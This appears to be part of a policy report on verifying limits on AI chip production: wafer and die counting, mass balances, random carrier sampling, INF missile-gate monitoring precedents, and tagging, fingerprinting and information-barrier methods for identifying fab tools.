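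At packaging, most accelerators are easy to recognise by their memory stacks. In the packages most of them use, the processor die lies face down, so a visible-light camera would record only a blank rectangle of silicon. The camera must not be sensitive to near infrared, because silicon is transparent at those wavelengths and the circuits would be visible through it. Memory stacks are an imperfect marker, because some network and scientific processors also use them, while Groq's inference chips keep their data in memory on the die.

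At final test, a machine presses each finished part into a socket and runs it. A large accelerator draws hundreds of watts and a phone chip only a few, so even a power meter would tell them apart. Counting each test as a chip would give too high a total, because makers test many parts more than once, for example hot and cold. The counter would need to read each part's serial number inside the barrier and discard repeats. If the host declares a product as an ordinary chip, inspectors could also check it without access to the plant, by buying samples on the open market. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, independent analysts can infer a chip's performance by taking a finished one apart.

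### Making the counts check each other

If the host has falsified one counter, a second count elsewhere may expose it. For wafers, the balance over a month is:

wafers in the plant at the start + wafers started = wafers shipped + wafers scrapped + wafers in the plant at the end

Nuclear inspectors use the same kind of balance and call any difference "material unaccounted for". In a plant that handles uranium as powder or gas, small differences are normal because every measurement has an error. Wafers are easier to audit because they are separate objects with codes on them, so the difference should be zero, and inspectors can ask the host to explain a single missing carrier.

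The stock inside the plant complicates the balance. A fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month and takes three months to finish them has about 60,000 wafers in progress, so a 1% mistake in the stocktake is an error of 600 wafers. Leaving the stock out can produce a larger error. If the fab is expanding by 5% a month, the wafers that leave this month were started three months ago, when the fab was starting about 17,300 a month. Comparing this month's starts with this month's shipments would show a gap of 2,700 wafers, although the host has done nothing wrong. The instrument therefore has to count the stock or match each batch with its own start, which means storing a record of every batch for months. Test wafers complicate the balance too. Fabs run blank wafers through their tools to check them, then polish and reuse them, and a host could label a product wafer as a test wafer.

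Counts from two sensors are only independent if the host can't alter both in the same way. If the fab's control software supplies the figures for wafers started, shipped and scrapped, the host can edit all three so that they balance. Memory stacks give a better cross-check because other companies usually make them, so a record of deliveries exists outside the foundry. If a type of accelerator uses six stacks and a packaging plant receives 600,000 stacks, the plant can make at most 100,000 accelerators. If it reports making 90,000, it has to account for the other 60,000 stacks as inventory or losses. To hide accelerators from this comparison, a foundry would need the help of a memory maker, usually in another country. The comparison is much weaker where one country's companies make both the memory and the accelerators.

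### Scrap and rework

Every balance has an entry for failures, and the host decides what goes into it. A fab that processes 20,000 accelerator wafers a month, with 64 dies on each and a yield of 60%, makes 1,280,000 dies, of which 768,000 work and 512,000 fail. If the host books 7,680 working dies as failures, the number of rejects grows by 1.5% and the apparent yield falls from 60% to 59.4%. This is the same trick as in the earlier yield example, but it is much harder to detect.

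Whole wafers can disappear in the same way. When a tool fault spoils one layer, the fab may scrap every wafer in the carrier, even if some of the dies would have worked. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether an engineer was right to scrap them.

A host could also hide production by passing it off as rework. When the pattern on a wafer's light-sensitive coating is misaligned, the fab strips the coating off and exposes the wafer again, so the lithography counter registers two exposures for one layer. Suppose each of the 20,000 wafers needs 20 extreme ultraviolet exposures, or 400,000 in all. Reworking 2% of them adds 8,000. A host that did no rework could use those 8,000 exposures to make 400 extra wafers, and the total would be the same. The monitoring party could ask for the true rework rate, but the fab wants to keep that kind of process data secret. A monitor that reads wafer codes inside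 the barrier and counts each wafer once per layer wouldn't need the rework rate, as long as the host can't put the same code on two wafers.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues counts finished AI chips that are broken, defective or surplus as working chips until the treaty's technical body certifies their destruction, and it forbids salvaging or reselling their parts without permission. Extending this rule to rejected dies and wafers would remove most of the benefit of false scrap reports, because the host would have to hand over an object for each die or wafer it reported as scrap.

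Inspectors would then have to make sure that the right objects reach the shredder. Weighing the debris is not enough, since 200 blank wafers leave the same 26 kilograms of silicon as 200 accelerator wafers. A sensor would have to confirm the code and pattern on each wafer just before the machine crushes it. Fabs also have good reason to keep some rejects, because engineers cut failed dies open to find out what went wrong and improve yields. Allowing the fab's laboratory to keep 1% of the rejects would give it 5,120 dies a month, two-thirds of the 7,680 in the example. The laboratory would need its own count, and the remains would go to the shredder afterwards.

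### Catching a 1% diversion

The same fab can illustrate how much random checking achieves. Its 20,000 wafers a month travel in 800 carriers of 25. If the host diverts 1% of them, it gets 8 carriers, or 200 wafers. At 64 dies a wafer and a yield of 60%, those wafers contain about 7,680 good dies. If each die is roughly equal to an NVIDIA H100, one month's diversion is enough for 480 clusters of 16 accelerators. Scher and colleagues would require owners to declare any cluster larger than 16 H100s.

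Suppose inspectors choose 10% of the carriers at random, open them and compare the contents with the declaration. The chance that they miss a given diverted carrier is about 0.9, and the chance that they miss all eight is about 0.9⁸, or 0.43. So they have a 57% chance of catching at least one. If they check 25% of the carriers, that chance rises to 90%.

| Carriers checked in a month | Chance of catching at least one of 8 diverted carriers | The same, if a check spots only half of the diverted carriers it covers | Chance of catching a single diverted carrier |
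|---|---|---|---|
| 80 (10%) | 57% | 34% | 10% |
| 200 (25%) | 90% | 66% | 25% |
| 400 (50%) | 99.6% | 90% | 50% |

The host is more likely to be caught if it diverts carriers repeatedly. If it diverts eight carriers every month and inspectors check 10% of all carriers, they have a 92% chance of catching it within three months. A host that diverts one carrier once has a 90% chance of escaping detection and gains 960 good dies, still enough for 60 of those clusters. The number of carriers to check therefore depends on how many accelerators the agreement treats as significant.

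The workload is modest, at about three carriers a day to open 10% of them and seven to open 25%. The main difficulty is that the table assumes the diverted carriers are among the 800 from which the inspectors draw. If the host takes its eight carriers out through an unwatched door and books them as scrap, the inspectors can check every remaining carrier and find nothing. The draw therefore has to include scrapped carriers, and carriers must not be able to leave the plant unobserved. An automatic counter could cover every carrier, and inspectors would then open carriers at random mainly to test the counter.

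### The gates at Votkinsk and Magna

The longest trial of counting at a factory gate took place at missile plants. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20, a missile that the Votkinsk plant, about 1,000 kilometres north-east of Moscow, had assembled. The plant went on making the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter in a history of the inspections, the Americans wanted to be there because the two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars. The clearest difference was inside, where the second stage was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres long on the SS-25.

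American inspectors arrived on 2 July 1988. Up to 30 could live at the site and monitor the gate around the clock. In return, Soviet inspectors went on the same day to a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile. They patrolled a two-mile fence and watched 400 to 500 vehicles pass in and out each week. Both sides would have lost the right to monitor if, after the second year, the Soviet Union had gone twelve months without assembling a missile that looked like a banned one.

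The two governments set the detailed rules in December 1989, in the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*. Votkinsk had one railway line and one road out. The host had to give half an hour's notice before a large vehicle left, and infrared beams measured each vehicle as it drove through at no more than ten kilometres an hour. Any railcar shorter than 14 metres could pass freely. The treaty had allowed inspectors to weigh vehicles, but the memorandum dropped weighing at both gates and relied on length. Inspectors could look inside a long railcar if the host declared that it held no missile, and a railcar declared to hold a missile went to an X-ray system called CargoScan.

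CargoScan had to show the length and diameter of the second stage without showing how the missile worked. Its picture could cover only the cylindrical part of the stage, 307 centimetres long, plus 25 centimetres at one end and 7 at the other. It could not include anything within 69.5 centimetres of the missile's centre line. In the remaining strips along the top and bottom, inspectors could find the edges of the casing and the points where its ends began to curve. Each pixel covered 7.2 millimetres, so the 20-centimetre difference between the two missiles came to about 28 pixels.

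Both sides could check that the machine kept to these limits. The host marked on the outside of the railcar where the beam should start and stop, and could shield the forbidden parts. It also fixed small radiation detectors inside and outside the permitted zone, and both sides read them after each scan. If the X-rays had reached outside the zone, the inspectors had to erase the image while the host watched, and start again. The inspectors could not switch the machine on without telling the host, which could measure the beam with its own equipment.

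Under the memorandum, if the inspectors could not repair CargoScan within four hours, the missile could leave without a scan, unless the host or an event beyond anyone's control had caused the fault. So the monitoring party could not hold up deliveries with a broken machine, and the host gained nothing by breaking it. The inspectors could also pick eight missiles a year and have the host open the canisters.

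The two sides quarreled despite these rules. American technicians installed the X-ray source in January 1990 and declared the system ready. In late February, Soviet officials objected to the storage of images on magnetic tape, the joint operating procedures and the radiation safety rules. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant, and the Soviet side refused to let it go through CargoScan. Both sides agreed to leave the railcar in a building inside the American compound, under constant American observation, while their governments conferred.

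On the evening of 9 March the plant took the railcar back and announced that others would leave without scans. The American commander, Roy Peterson, had the railcar photographed and asked the Soviets to open the canister, which they did. Two more missiles left after inspections by hand. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990) reported that Secretary of State James Baker had sent a protest letter to Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, and that Moscow wanted to be sure the machine would not photograph more of the missile than necessary. The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* calls the episode a rare low point in carrying out the treaty. Experts from both countries spent five days at the plant and agreed on technical and procedural changes, and by the end of March the machine was scanning railcars.

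CargoScan, a central part of the American plan, began routine work 20 months after the inspectors arrived. Until then, the inspectors relied on manual measurements and the eight openings a year. According to DTRA, the US defence agency then responsible for the inspections, monitoring at both gates ended on 31 May 2001.

### What carries over to a fab

CargoScan showed inspectors the picture itself, without an information barrier, and protected the missile by limiting what the machine measured. A fab monitor could do the same with a metal plate that hides most of the wafer from a camera, or a lens too coarse to resolve circuits. The two governments agreed on a similar limit for the Soviet X-ray system at Magna, which they put off installing. Its resolution was to be no better than 10 millimetres. A host can check a limit on the sensor more easily than a limit in software, and the detectors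 on the railcar show one way to do it. A fab could put its own light sensors beside a packaging camera to confirm that the camera uses no infrared.

Random openings would carry over well because they need no complicated equipment and still work when the main instrument fails or the parties are arguing about it. A written rule for breakdowns would also carry over well, although four hours is a long time in a busy fab. At 800 carriers a month, four carriers leave in that time with about 3,840 good accelerator dies, half of the monthly diversion in the example. A fab would need a spare counter or a locked store where carriers wait during repairs.

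In the 1990 dispute, the host refused to let the machine run only ten weeks into the memorandum, which already included the limits on the image, the erasure rule and the detectors. The argument was partly about where the images went after the scan. A fab's owner would have the same worry about any monitor that stores data, and a stopped production line would put much more pressure on both sides than a parked railcar did.

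Other parts of the precedent don't transfer. The inspectors at Votkinsk could ignore short railcars, but the 7,680 dies in the example weigh about 11 kilograms and would fit in a rucksack. Some vehicles at Magna were exempt from searches, including nitroglycerin tankers, which drove through without stopping once the Soviet inspectors had measured one of each type. Chip plants receive toxic and flammable gases and send out chemical waste, and their safety staff would ask for the same exemption.

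The INF inspectors also had a simpler task, because the treaty allowed no SS-20s and a single one would have proved a violation. A cap on accelerators allows most of what leaves the fab, so inspectors would be looking for an excess of permitted goods. Missiles were also ready to use when they reached the Votkinsk gate, whereas accelerator wafers leaving a fab still need packaging and testing. A count at the fab gate would cover only the first part of this process, so the counters at packaging and final test matter too.

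### Plants that nobody declared

Such counters cover only declared plants. A perfect count at one fab would miss wafers from a fab the monitoring party doesn't know about, and chips that left before the counting began. For example, in the week before news of the Votkinsk dispute broke, it emerged that East Germany secretly held 24 Soviet SS-23 missiles, a type the INF Treaty banned and Votkinsk had once assembled. Moscow said it had handed them over before the treaty took effect, the Los Angeles Times reported. If so, no inspector at the gate could have seen them leave. Chip companies also hold stocks of finished wafers, dies and memory, so an agreement would need an opening inventory of them.

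Hiding a whole advanced fab would be much harder than hiding 24 missiles. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that covert fabs cannot currently make frontier AI chips because the plants needed are too large and complex to build in secret. Scher and colleagues estimate that only two or three plants can run the TSMC process behind most AI chips, although they acknowledge that China's own supply chain is growing. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists ways to look for new plants, such as monitoring industrial construction and controlling sales of lithography machines and silicon wafers.

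These arguments are persuasive for a new leading-edge fab, but weaker for an existing fab that its owner declares as a maker of phone chips, or for an extra production line in a building next to a declared one. Packaging plants are a bigger worry because they are smaller and cheaper than fabs and could receive diverted dies without attracting much attention. The 7,680 diverted dies would need about 46,000 memory stacks at six each, so an undeclared packaging plant might first show up in the memory makers' delivery records.

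## Confirming that a tool is the declared one

A fab cannot process more wafers than its busiest group of tools can handle. A verified list of tools therefore gives the monitoring party a ceiling on production that doesn't depend on any wafer counter. The fab in the earlier example processes 20,000 wafers a month, which takes about 400,000 extreme ultraviolet exposures. If each lithography machine (scanner) averages 2,000 exposures a day, seven scanners can do 420,000 in a 30-day month, enough for 21,000 wafers. An eighth scanner in an undeclared hall would add capacity for 3,000 wafers a month. At the same yield as before, that is about 115,000 good dies, fifteen times the 1% diversion.

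The ceiling holds only if the tools on the floor are the declared ones. A host could put a faster scanner inside the casing of an older model, or move a declared scanner to a secret site and leave a retired one in its place. So the monitoring party needs to know each machine's model, and often which individual machine it is.

An identifier has to be stronger where there is more opportunity to cheat. Tolk (1992) of Sandia, in *Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components*, wrote that designers should first ask how much an adversary would spend on a forgery and how long he would be alone with the item. An extreme ultraviolet scanner weighs about 180 tonnes, arrives in dozens of containers and takes months to install, so inspectors who visit every few weeks would probably notice a swap from the building work alone. The machines that mount dies in a packaging plant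 are small enough to move by forklift. Strong identifiers may therefore matter more in packaging than in lithography, although scanners get most of the attention.

### Serial numbers and New START

Reading a serial number is the least intrusive check, but it proves only that the machine carries a plate with that number, and a host with a workshop can forge a plate. The number becomes useful when inspectors compare it with records the host does not control, especially the maker's list of machines sold. A number the maker never issued, or the same number on two machines, would reveal a forgery.

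The United States developed tags for missile rocket motors but didn't use them. In the slides *US START TID Development Program*, Fuller (2006), who managed the work at the Department of Energy, puts the cost at $30 million over six years. American laboratories designed the tags and attacked each other's designs, and a Pentagon-led group accepted two methods in 1991–92. But the START I treaty, signed in July 1991, required only non-repeating identifiers that were "host supplied, host applied" and that inspectors could read. Fuller suspects that one or both governments found the tags too complicated or too intrusive, or that political convenience decided the matter.

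New START, the treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011, kept the simple approach. Each country gave every treaty-limited missile and heavy bomber a unique alphanumeric identifier. The two sides exchanged databases of the identifiers twice a year and notified each other of changes, and inspectors compared the numbers they read on site with the database. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, so no inspector checked the identifiers for the treaty's last nearly six years. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor, which ended the right to read the identifiers.

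*Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* (DeLand, Glaser and colleagues, 2017) revisits the "buddy tag", a token that stays near a warhead without being attached to it, because hosts may reject ordinary tags as unsafe or intrusive. The monitoring party issues as many tokens as the treaty allows warheads. At a short-notice inspection, the host must show one token for each warhead at the site, and a motion sensor inside each token would show whether it had just been moved there. Toolmakers would like this arrangement because nobody handles their machines. It would enforce a limit on the number of scanners but would not show what model they are.

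### Tags that are hard to copy

Tolk lists four principles of forgery, which he credits to his colleague Don Bauder. Anyone with the technology used to make a designed pattern can duplicate it. A forger can also copy any surface feature and any two-dimensional pattern, however complicated. The hardest thing to copy is a multidimensional pattern produced by a random process.

Sandia's reflective particle tag follows the last principle. The inspector paints the item with a patch of clear plastic containing flakes of hematite, a shiny iron ore. Different flakes light up depending on the angle of the lamp. *Tagging RDT&E* (Hill, Dreasei and McCann, 1994) reports that the tag reader recorded the patch under 20 lighting angles and a computer compared the pictures with the originals. A forger would have to set thousands of flakes in the right places and at the right tilt.

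Sandia later automated the reader. In *Automated Reflective Particle Tag System for Physical Authentication*, Merkle, Horak and colleagues (2010) ran 1,543 trials on three tags, removing and repositioning the camera each time. The system completed 86% of the trials and recognised the tag in all of them. Most failures occurred because the software could not read the printed label beside the tag. The trials measured how reliably the reader accepts a genuine tag and included no forgery attempts.

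Fuller recalls that Lawrence Livermore, working for the US Joint Staff, defeated Sandia's first version of the tag by forgery in 1988–89. The improved version withstood later attacks. The tag is also difficult to peel off and move to another item, because Sandia chose an adhesive that breaks into small pieces.

The host could more easily leave the tag alone and change the machine behind it. The tag proves that a surface is the one the inspector painted, so on a scanner it would have to go on the main frame, not on an easily removed cover panel. Even then, the host could replace the light source or the wafer stage without disturbing the tag.

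Fabs would object because iron contaminates silicon and ruins transistors. Merkle and colleagues prepared surfaces by rubbing them with a light abrasive, and their flakes averaged 0.18 millimetres across. Few managers would allow the abrasive or the flakes in a cleanroom. The team also designed a version with a frame and a cover, which might be acceptable if the toolmaker applied it at its own factory before shipping the machine.

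### Fingerprints in the material

Inspectors could identify a solid part by the random pattern in its microstructure, without attaching a tag. *Ultrasonic Intrinsic Tagging for Unique Item Identification* (Good, Tanner and colleagues, 2016) describes the method. An operator places a probe on the surface and sends an ultrasonic wave into the part, and the instrument makes an image from the echoes that the microstructure scatters back. The image depends on exactly where the operator places the probe, as well as on the part.

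In early tests, Hill and colleagues found that signatures from fibreglass and graphite composites were unique, and the chance of accepting the wrong item was very low. But the reader too often rejected the right item, because small errors in positioning the probe changed the image. Nobody knew whether the signature would stay stable for years, either. Fuller says the US military readied this tag for deployment, but Hill and colleagues, in their report to the agency concerned, write that the agency did not take the tag into industrial production after the laboratory recommended shelving it.

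Pacific Northwest National Laboratory later returned to the method and tested it blind. *Ultrasonic Intrinsic Tagging for Nuclear Disarmament* (2003) reports that the team had to identify one of five inert training parts from the signatures alone, and it expresses high confidence in the system. The test used only five parts, none of which had spent years in service.

Welds can also serve as fingerprints, because the metal in a weld crystallises in a random pattern. A coil can record that pattern by inducing eddy currents in the metal. Sandia uses this method to identify the sealed steel box of one of its instruments, and a scan takes about ten minutes. The frame of a fab tool may have suitable welds. Ultrasonic probes usually touch the part through a gel or liquid, which is a concern in a cleanroom. *Laser Based Ultrasound for Verification of Circuit Card Assemblies* describes a first evaluation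 of a dry alternative, in which a laser pulse creates the sound and an optical device detects it.

The host can defeat an intrinsic fingerprint by moving the fingerprinted part into another machine. Fuller considers buried features, features of the whole item, and active electronic tags the most secure. Los Alamos tried fingerprinting whole missiles by vibrating them at a range of frequencies and recording the resonances. Hill and colleagues thought the method promising but wanted more repeatable signatures. A scanner would be hard to fingerprint this way because its maker isolates it from vibration.

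### Matching a signature with a template

A tag doesn't show what a machine is, so the monitoring party can measure a physical signature of the machine and compare it with a template taken from a genuine item. Warhead researchers turned to templates partly because a list of attributes can be incomplete. Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2018), in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, point out that a fake could pass every test on such a list. The template comparison uses the whole signature, but the template then contains the secret, and someone has to store it.

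Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York proposed an early solution. Sastre (1988), in *CIVET a Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology*, imagined an impartial inspector who could see everything, report one bit, and then have his memory erased. CIVET replaced him with a simple computer that kept no data after the measurement. The version Brookhaven built measured the strengths of the gamma-ray lines that uranium and plutonium emit, compared objects with each other or with a template, and showed only a go or no-go result.

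*Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001) explains how the two sides shared control of the template. CIVET kept all its programs and data on four removable memory cards. The host controlled the card with the template. The monitoring party supplied another card, with data that unscrambled the addresses on the template card and a check code for every word of the program. Without the monitoring party's card, the computer could not locate the template's data, and it stopped if any instruction differed from the agreed program. The monitoring party never held the template, and the host could not use or alter it alone.

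Sandia's Trusted Radiation Identification System, or TRIS, solved the same problem with digital signatures, as Seager, Mitchell and colleagues (2001) describe in *Trusted Radiation Identification System*. A sealed processor, which the host provides, records the gamma rays from the item, subtracts the background and sorts the rest into 17 energy groups. This coarse spectrum is the template. The processor combines a random number from the host with one from the inspector to make a private key and a public key. It signs the template with the private key, which is lost when the power goes off. Neither side can work out the private key from its own number, so neither can sign a substitute later. At each inspection, the processor uses the public key, which need not be secret, to check that the template is the original.

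To compare a new item with the template, TRIS calculates a reduced chi-square, which in its simplest form is:

χ² = (1/17) × Σ (measured − template)² / variance

The variance in each energy group allows for random counting error and ordinary differences between items of the same type. If the two spectra differ only by random error, the result is close to 1. TRIS confirms a match if the result is below 4. The result is roughly 4 if every group is off by twice its expected error, or if one group is off by about eight times its expected error and the others agree exactly. A fake that differs from the real item in only one energy group could therefore differ considerably in that group and still pass.

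American and British teams tried both systems on real weapon parts. In March 2003 they measured unknown classified British objects in sealed containers, according to a joint review by the United Kingdom and NNSA, the US nuclear weapons agency. Both CIVET and TRIS showed capabilities that could be of significant value for monitored dismantlement, and the exercise showed how carefully teams must measure background radiation in a working nuclear plant. Across all the campaigns, no single technique could confirm every attribute that a host might declare. Sandia has kept developing TRIS, and *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) describes the latest version.

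An earlier demonstration at Pantex, the Texas plant where the United States assembles and dismantles warheads, is more relevant to tools. Tewell (2014), in *Template Measurement Approach*, reports that CIVET and two other template systems clearly distinguished between types of weapon or component, but that identifying an individual item was very difficult. If that holds for scanners, inspectors could use a template to confirm the model but would still need a tag or fingerprint to confirm the individual machine.

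Nobody seems to have published a template for a fab tool. One candidate is the frequency at which an extreme ultraviolet scanner's light source fires a laser at droplets of tin, about 50,000 times a second. Older scanners have no such source, so the frequency would distinguish the two kinds from outside the covers. The pattern of power use during exposure might distinguish models, but it would also reveal how fast the fab is running, so it would have to stay behind the barrier.

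A host can attack the measurement as well as the template. Russian experts who studied CIVET with Vanier and colleagues saw that a host could replace the object or secretly irradiate the detector through a wall, ceiling or floor. They wanted the monitoring party to watch the object throughout and measure the background before and during the test. In a fab, a loudspeaker or an electrical load could similarly imitate a tool's signature. The designers of a newer open system at Princeton, described in *Low-resolution gamma-ray spectrometry for an information barrier*, also warn that earlier template systems may miss some ways of cheating. Their system compares three signatures of an item instead of one.

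### Where the first template comes from

If the item used as the template is a fake, every later fake of the same kind will match it. Vavrek and colleagues describe how to establish an authentic template as an open question whose full answer requires classified knowledge of how a country has handled its warheads.

The usual proposal is to select the first item without warning, from a place where the host could not risk using a fake. Cochran (1991) suggested sampling a few warheads at an initial random inspection and using their gamma rays as the fingerprint of the type. He preferred this to tagging every warhead on its way to dismantlement, since the host could easily substitute decoys for 10 or 20% of them. Vavrek and colleagues suggest an unannounced visit to a random launch site to select a random warhead from a missile on active duty, because a country that had put dummies on its missiles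 would have weakened its own deterrent.

A scanner that prints working chips cannot be a dummy, and inspectors can test it by using it, which they cannot do with a warhead at a missile base. They could hand the host a marked blank wafer, watch the scanner expose it and have an agreed laboratory measure the finest lines. If the lines are too fine for older machines to print in one exposure, the scanner is the advanced type. Inspectors could test all seven scanners in the building, so a single substitute would stand out.

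Somebody still has to vouch for the reference machine. The table sets out four possibilities, all of them inferences.

| Source of the reference | What it establishes | What it costs in trust |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner's maker | Model, serial number, build record and delivery address | The monitoring party relies on a company that earns money from the host and obeys its own government |
| An earlier joint inspection | Template of a machine that both sides watched working | Any deception at that visit carries over into every later match |
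| The same model in the monitoring party's country | Template that the host could not have staged | The host must accept a reference that its rival measured alone |
| A test exposure | That the machine can print fine patterns today | The host loses production time and reveals how well the scanner performs, and the test does not identify the individual machine |

The maker seems best placed to identify a scanner, since it knows every one it has sold and its engineers visit them regularly, but one side may not trust its word. ASML is subject to Dutch export rules that bar its most advanced machines from China, so Chinese officials might doubt what it said about a plant in Taiwan or the United States. American officials would have similar doubts about a Chinese company's word on a scanner in China, because the company would be vouching for its own government. A joint inspection with a test exposure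 therefore seems a stronger basis for confirming a scanner's identity, with the maker's records as a cross-check where the maker is foreign to the host country.

### Replaced parts and upgrades

Nuclear researchers could assume that a stored warhead changes little between checks, but fab tools change often. Service engineers replace mirrors, pumps, lasers and circuit boards on a scanner, and makers sell upgrades that let it expose more wafers an hour. So a signature taken in January may not match one taken in June, even if nobody has cheated.

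One answer is to fingerprint several places and allow one mismatch. Suppose the instrument reads five places on a machine, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly failing to match, independently of the others. An honest host then fails about 23% of checks if all five must match, and about 2% if four are enough.

That tolerance gives the host a slow way to cheat. If inspectors accept a tool when four of the five places match, and then record a new fingerprint for the fifth, the host can replace one fingerprinted part between visits. After five visits it has replaced them all, and the originals can go into an undeclared second machine. To prevent this, at least one place should be on a part that the maker never replaces, such as the main frame, and should have to match every time. The inspectors could also ask for removed modules, or for the maker's receipt for their return.

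Upgrades are harder to handle because they change what a machine can do without changing its identity. In the example fab, an upgrade that makes all seven scanners 15% faster adds as much capacity as an eighth scanner, but every tag would still be intact and every serial number correct. So the list of tools has to record each machine's configuration, and the parties have to recalculate the ceiling after each upgrade.

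### What the tool's own software reports

The plant's control software already identifies every tool. Most fab tools communicate through standard interfaces published by SEMI, the industry's trade association. When the plant's software opens a connection, the tool sends its model and software version. Newer standards can also describe the tool's modules and supplier. A monitor could collect this information from every tool in the building within minutes, and the version number might reveal an upgrade.

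However, the same connection carries recipes, alarms, each wafer's start and finish times, and readings from the tool's sensors. This makes it the most intrusive method, although it needs no inspector near the machine. A monitor could send only a query for the tool's identity and discard all other data, but the host would have to be certain that it could never send any other query. It would be safer for the host's software to send the query and pass the reply to the monitor through a one-way link.

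A reply on the host's network is also weak evidence. Engineers routinely test factory systems with programs that imitate tools, and a host could run one in place of a scanner it had moved. The maker could build a secret signing key into each machine, so that the monitor could send a random number and check the signed reply against the maker's list of keys. But this would prove only that the key still exists and that something on the network can reach it. The host could move the chip that holds the key, or forward the random number to the real machine at another site. Monitors would therefore also need to physically check at least a random sample of tools.

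### A check that returns only "match" or "no match"

The following procedure, inferred from the warhead instruments, uses physical fingerprints to identify the individual scanner and a template to confirm its model.

1. At an initial inspection, both sides watch each declared scanner expose a test wafer. The instrument then records ultrasonic or weld fingerprints at five agreed places, including the main frame, and the rhythm of the light source.
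2. The instrument signs these records with a key made from random numbers that both sides supply, as TRIS does. The host keeps the signed records, and the monitoring party keeps the public key.
3. On later visits, the monitoring party picks scanners by their position on the floor. The instrument first measures a metal reference block, to show that it is working, and then checks the signature on the stored record.
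4. It measures the scanner, compares the result with the record and shows "match" or "no match". It erases the measurements and does not repeat the test on request.
5. When the maker replaces a fingerprinted part, both sides attend and record the new one. The main frame's record never changes.

The result would reveal little about production, because the frame's structure is unrelated to recipes or yields. The main leak is in step 5, where a request for a joint visit shows when the fab is upgrading a machine. Visits on a fixed schedule, whether or not there is work to record, would hide the timing but could delay repairs, and a fab would not accept an idle scanner for long. It might be better to let the engineers work immediately, store the old part under seal and record the new one at the next visit.

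After a "no match", the first step should be to repeat the test once with the probe repositioned, because the fingerprints would sometimes fail to match on a correctly declared machine. If the repeat also fails, the host could offer a test exposure and the maker's service record, neither of which requires opening the machine. The check covers only machines that inspectors can reach, so they would still need to walk through the building and count the scanners. Each scanner weighs 180 tonnes, which would make it hard to hide from inspectors with access to every room.

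## Building the information barrier

The "match" or "no match" check on a scanner protects the host only if the raw ultrasonic image never leaves the instrument. A wafer counter's running total must also stay inside the instrument. American weapons laboratories built the best-documented barrier for such data into an instrument for the Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration, to show Russian experts that a machine could measure a warhead component without revealing its design. MacArthur (1999), in *Proposed Attribute Measurement System (AMS) with Information Barrier for the Mayak/PPIA Demonstration*, describes the instrument part by part, and most of the parts would have a counterpart in a fab monitor.

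### The parts of the barrier

Three detectors surround the container that holds the item. Shielded cables carry the detectors' signals into a metal cabinet, where four small computers each analyse the data for one set of measurements. A fifth computer, the computational block, combines the results and compares them with thresholds stored in read-only memory. All of this equipment handles secret information. The inspectors see only a panel of sixteen red and green lights outside the cabinet.

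The yes/no signals reach the lights through the data barrier, a simple circuit with no program that anyone could alter. Optical fibres carry the signals outwards only, so nothing can travel back from the display, and the fibres neither pick up nor radiate electrical signals. Each attribute result also passes through a flip-flop, a circuit that holds its last value until a clock pulse lets it change. The clock pulses once per measurement, so the lights showing these results cannot change more often than that.

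Electronics also emit radio waves, and a nearby receiver might pick up traces of what a computer is processing. The cabinet is rated at 30 decibels at 1 gigahertz, which cuts the power of an escaping signal to a thousandth. A receiver that could pick up the bare electronics from 30 metres away could still pick up the shielded ones from about one metre. The filter on the mains supply is much stronger, at more than 100 decibels, but its rating starts at 14 kilohertz, so slow changes in the instrument's power use could still reach the wall socket. MacArthur writes that only a measurement of the assembled system can prove that the shielding works, and that the host may have to keep people out of a zone around it.

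The computers keep their secret data in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. For extra assurance, staff press an emergency button before they open the cabinet, then release it and let the computers restart, which overwrites the working memory. They can repeat this as often as they like.

A separate circuit, the security watchdog, controls the power. *Proposed Attribute Measurement System (AMS) with Information Barrier* (MacArthur, Dransfield and colleagues, 1999) describes a watchdog built from relays, with no software or silicon chips. If anyone opens a cabinet door, a relay cuts the power to everything else. About 20 seconds later a second relay can restore it, but only if a specially modified container with a harmless test object is in place. That container presses one switch and misses another, whereas an ordinary container presses both and an empty chamber presses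 neither. The original design allowed power to return when the chamber was empty, so power could also have returned with a secret item inside if the item's container failed to press the switch. The revised circuit requires the test container to prevent this.

The watchdog's designers also considered its likely faults. Each relay needs a live current to pass power, each cabinet door has two switches, and a loose cable has the same effect as an open door. They conclude that faults will generally make the watchdog cut the power more often.

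Operating procedures guard against leaks that the hardware does not prevent. The host's handler, not the inspector, presses the buttons that start a measurement, and further presses have no effect once it has begun. Inspectors may not bring in their own radiation detectors, including the film badges that record a person's dose. In a fab, the equivalent rule would ban phones and smartwatches.

### Why the barrier has layers

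Whiteson and MacArthur (1999), in *Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier*, identify three routes by which secrets could leak from the instrument: the intended output, any other connection or operation that crosses the barrier (such as the power supply or a repair), and energy that the instrument radiates as sound, light or radio waves. A single wall would have to block all three perfectly, and one fault would release everything. They therefore recommend a series of filters, each of which leaves less to leak than the one before.

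*Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems* (White, 2012) describes the first filter in the demonstration instrument, a mechanical iris in front of each gamma-ray detector that kept the count rate the same for every item. The electronics therefore never received the true count rate, which could have indicated how much plutonium the container held. Each computer then processed only the data for its own measurements, the computational block reduced the results to yes or no, and the flip-flops let each answer through once. A fault in the flip-flops would expose only the answers, while a fault in the computational block could expose a few masses and ratios, but not the full spectrum.

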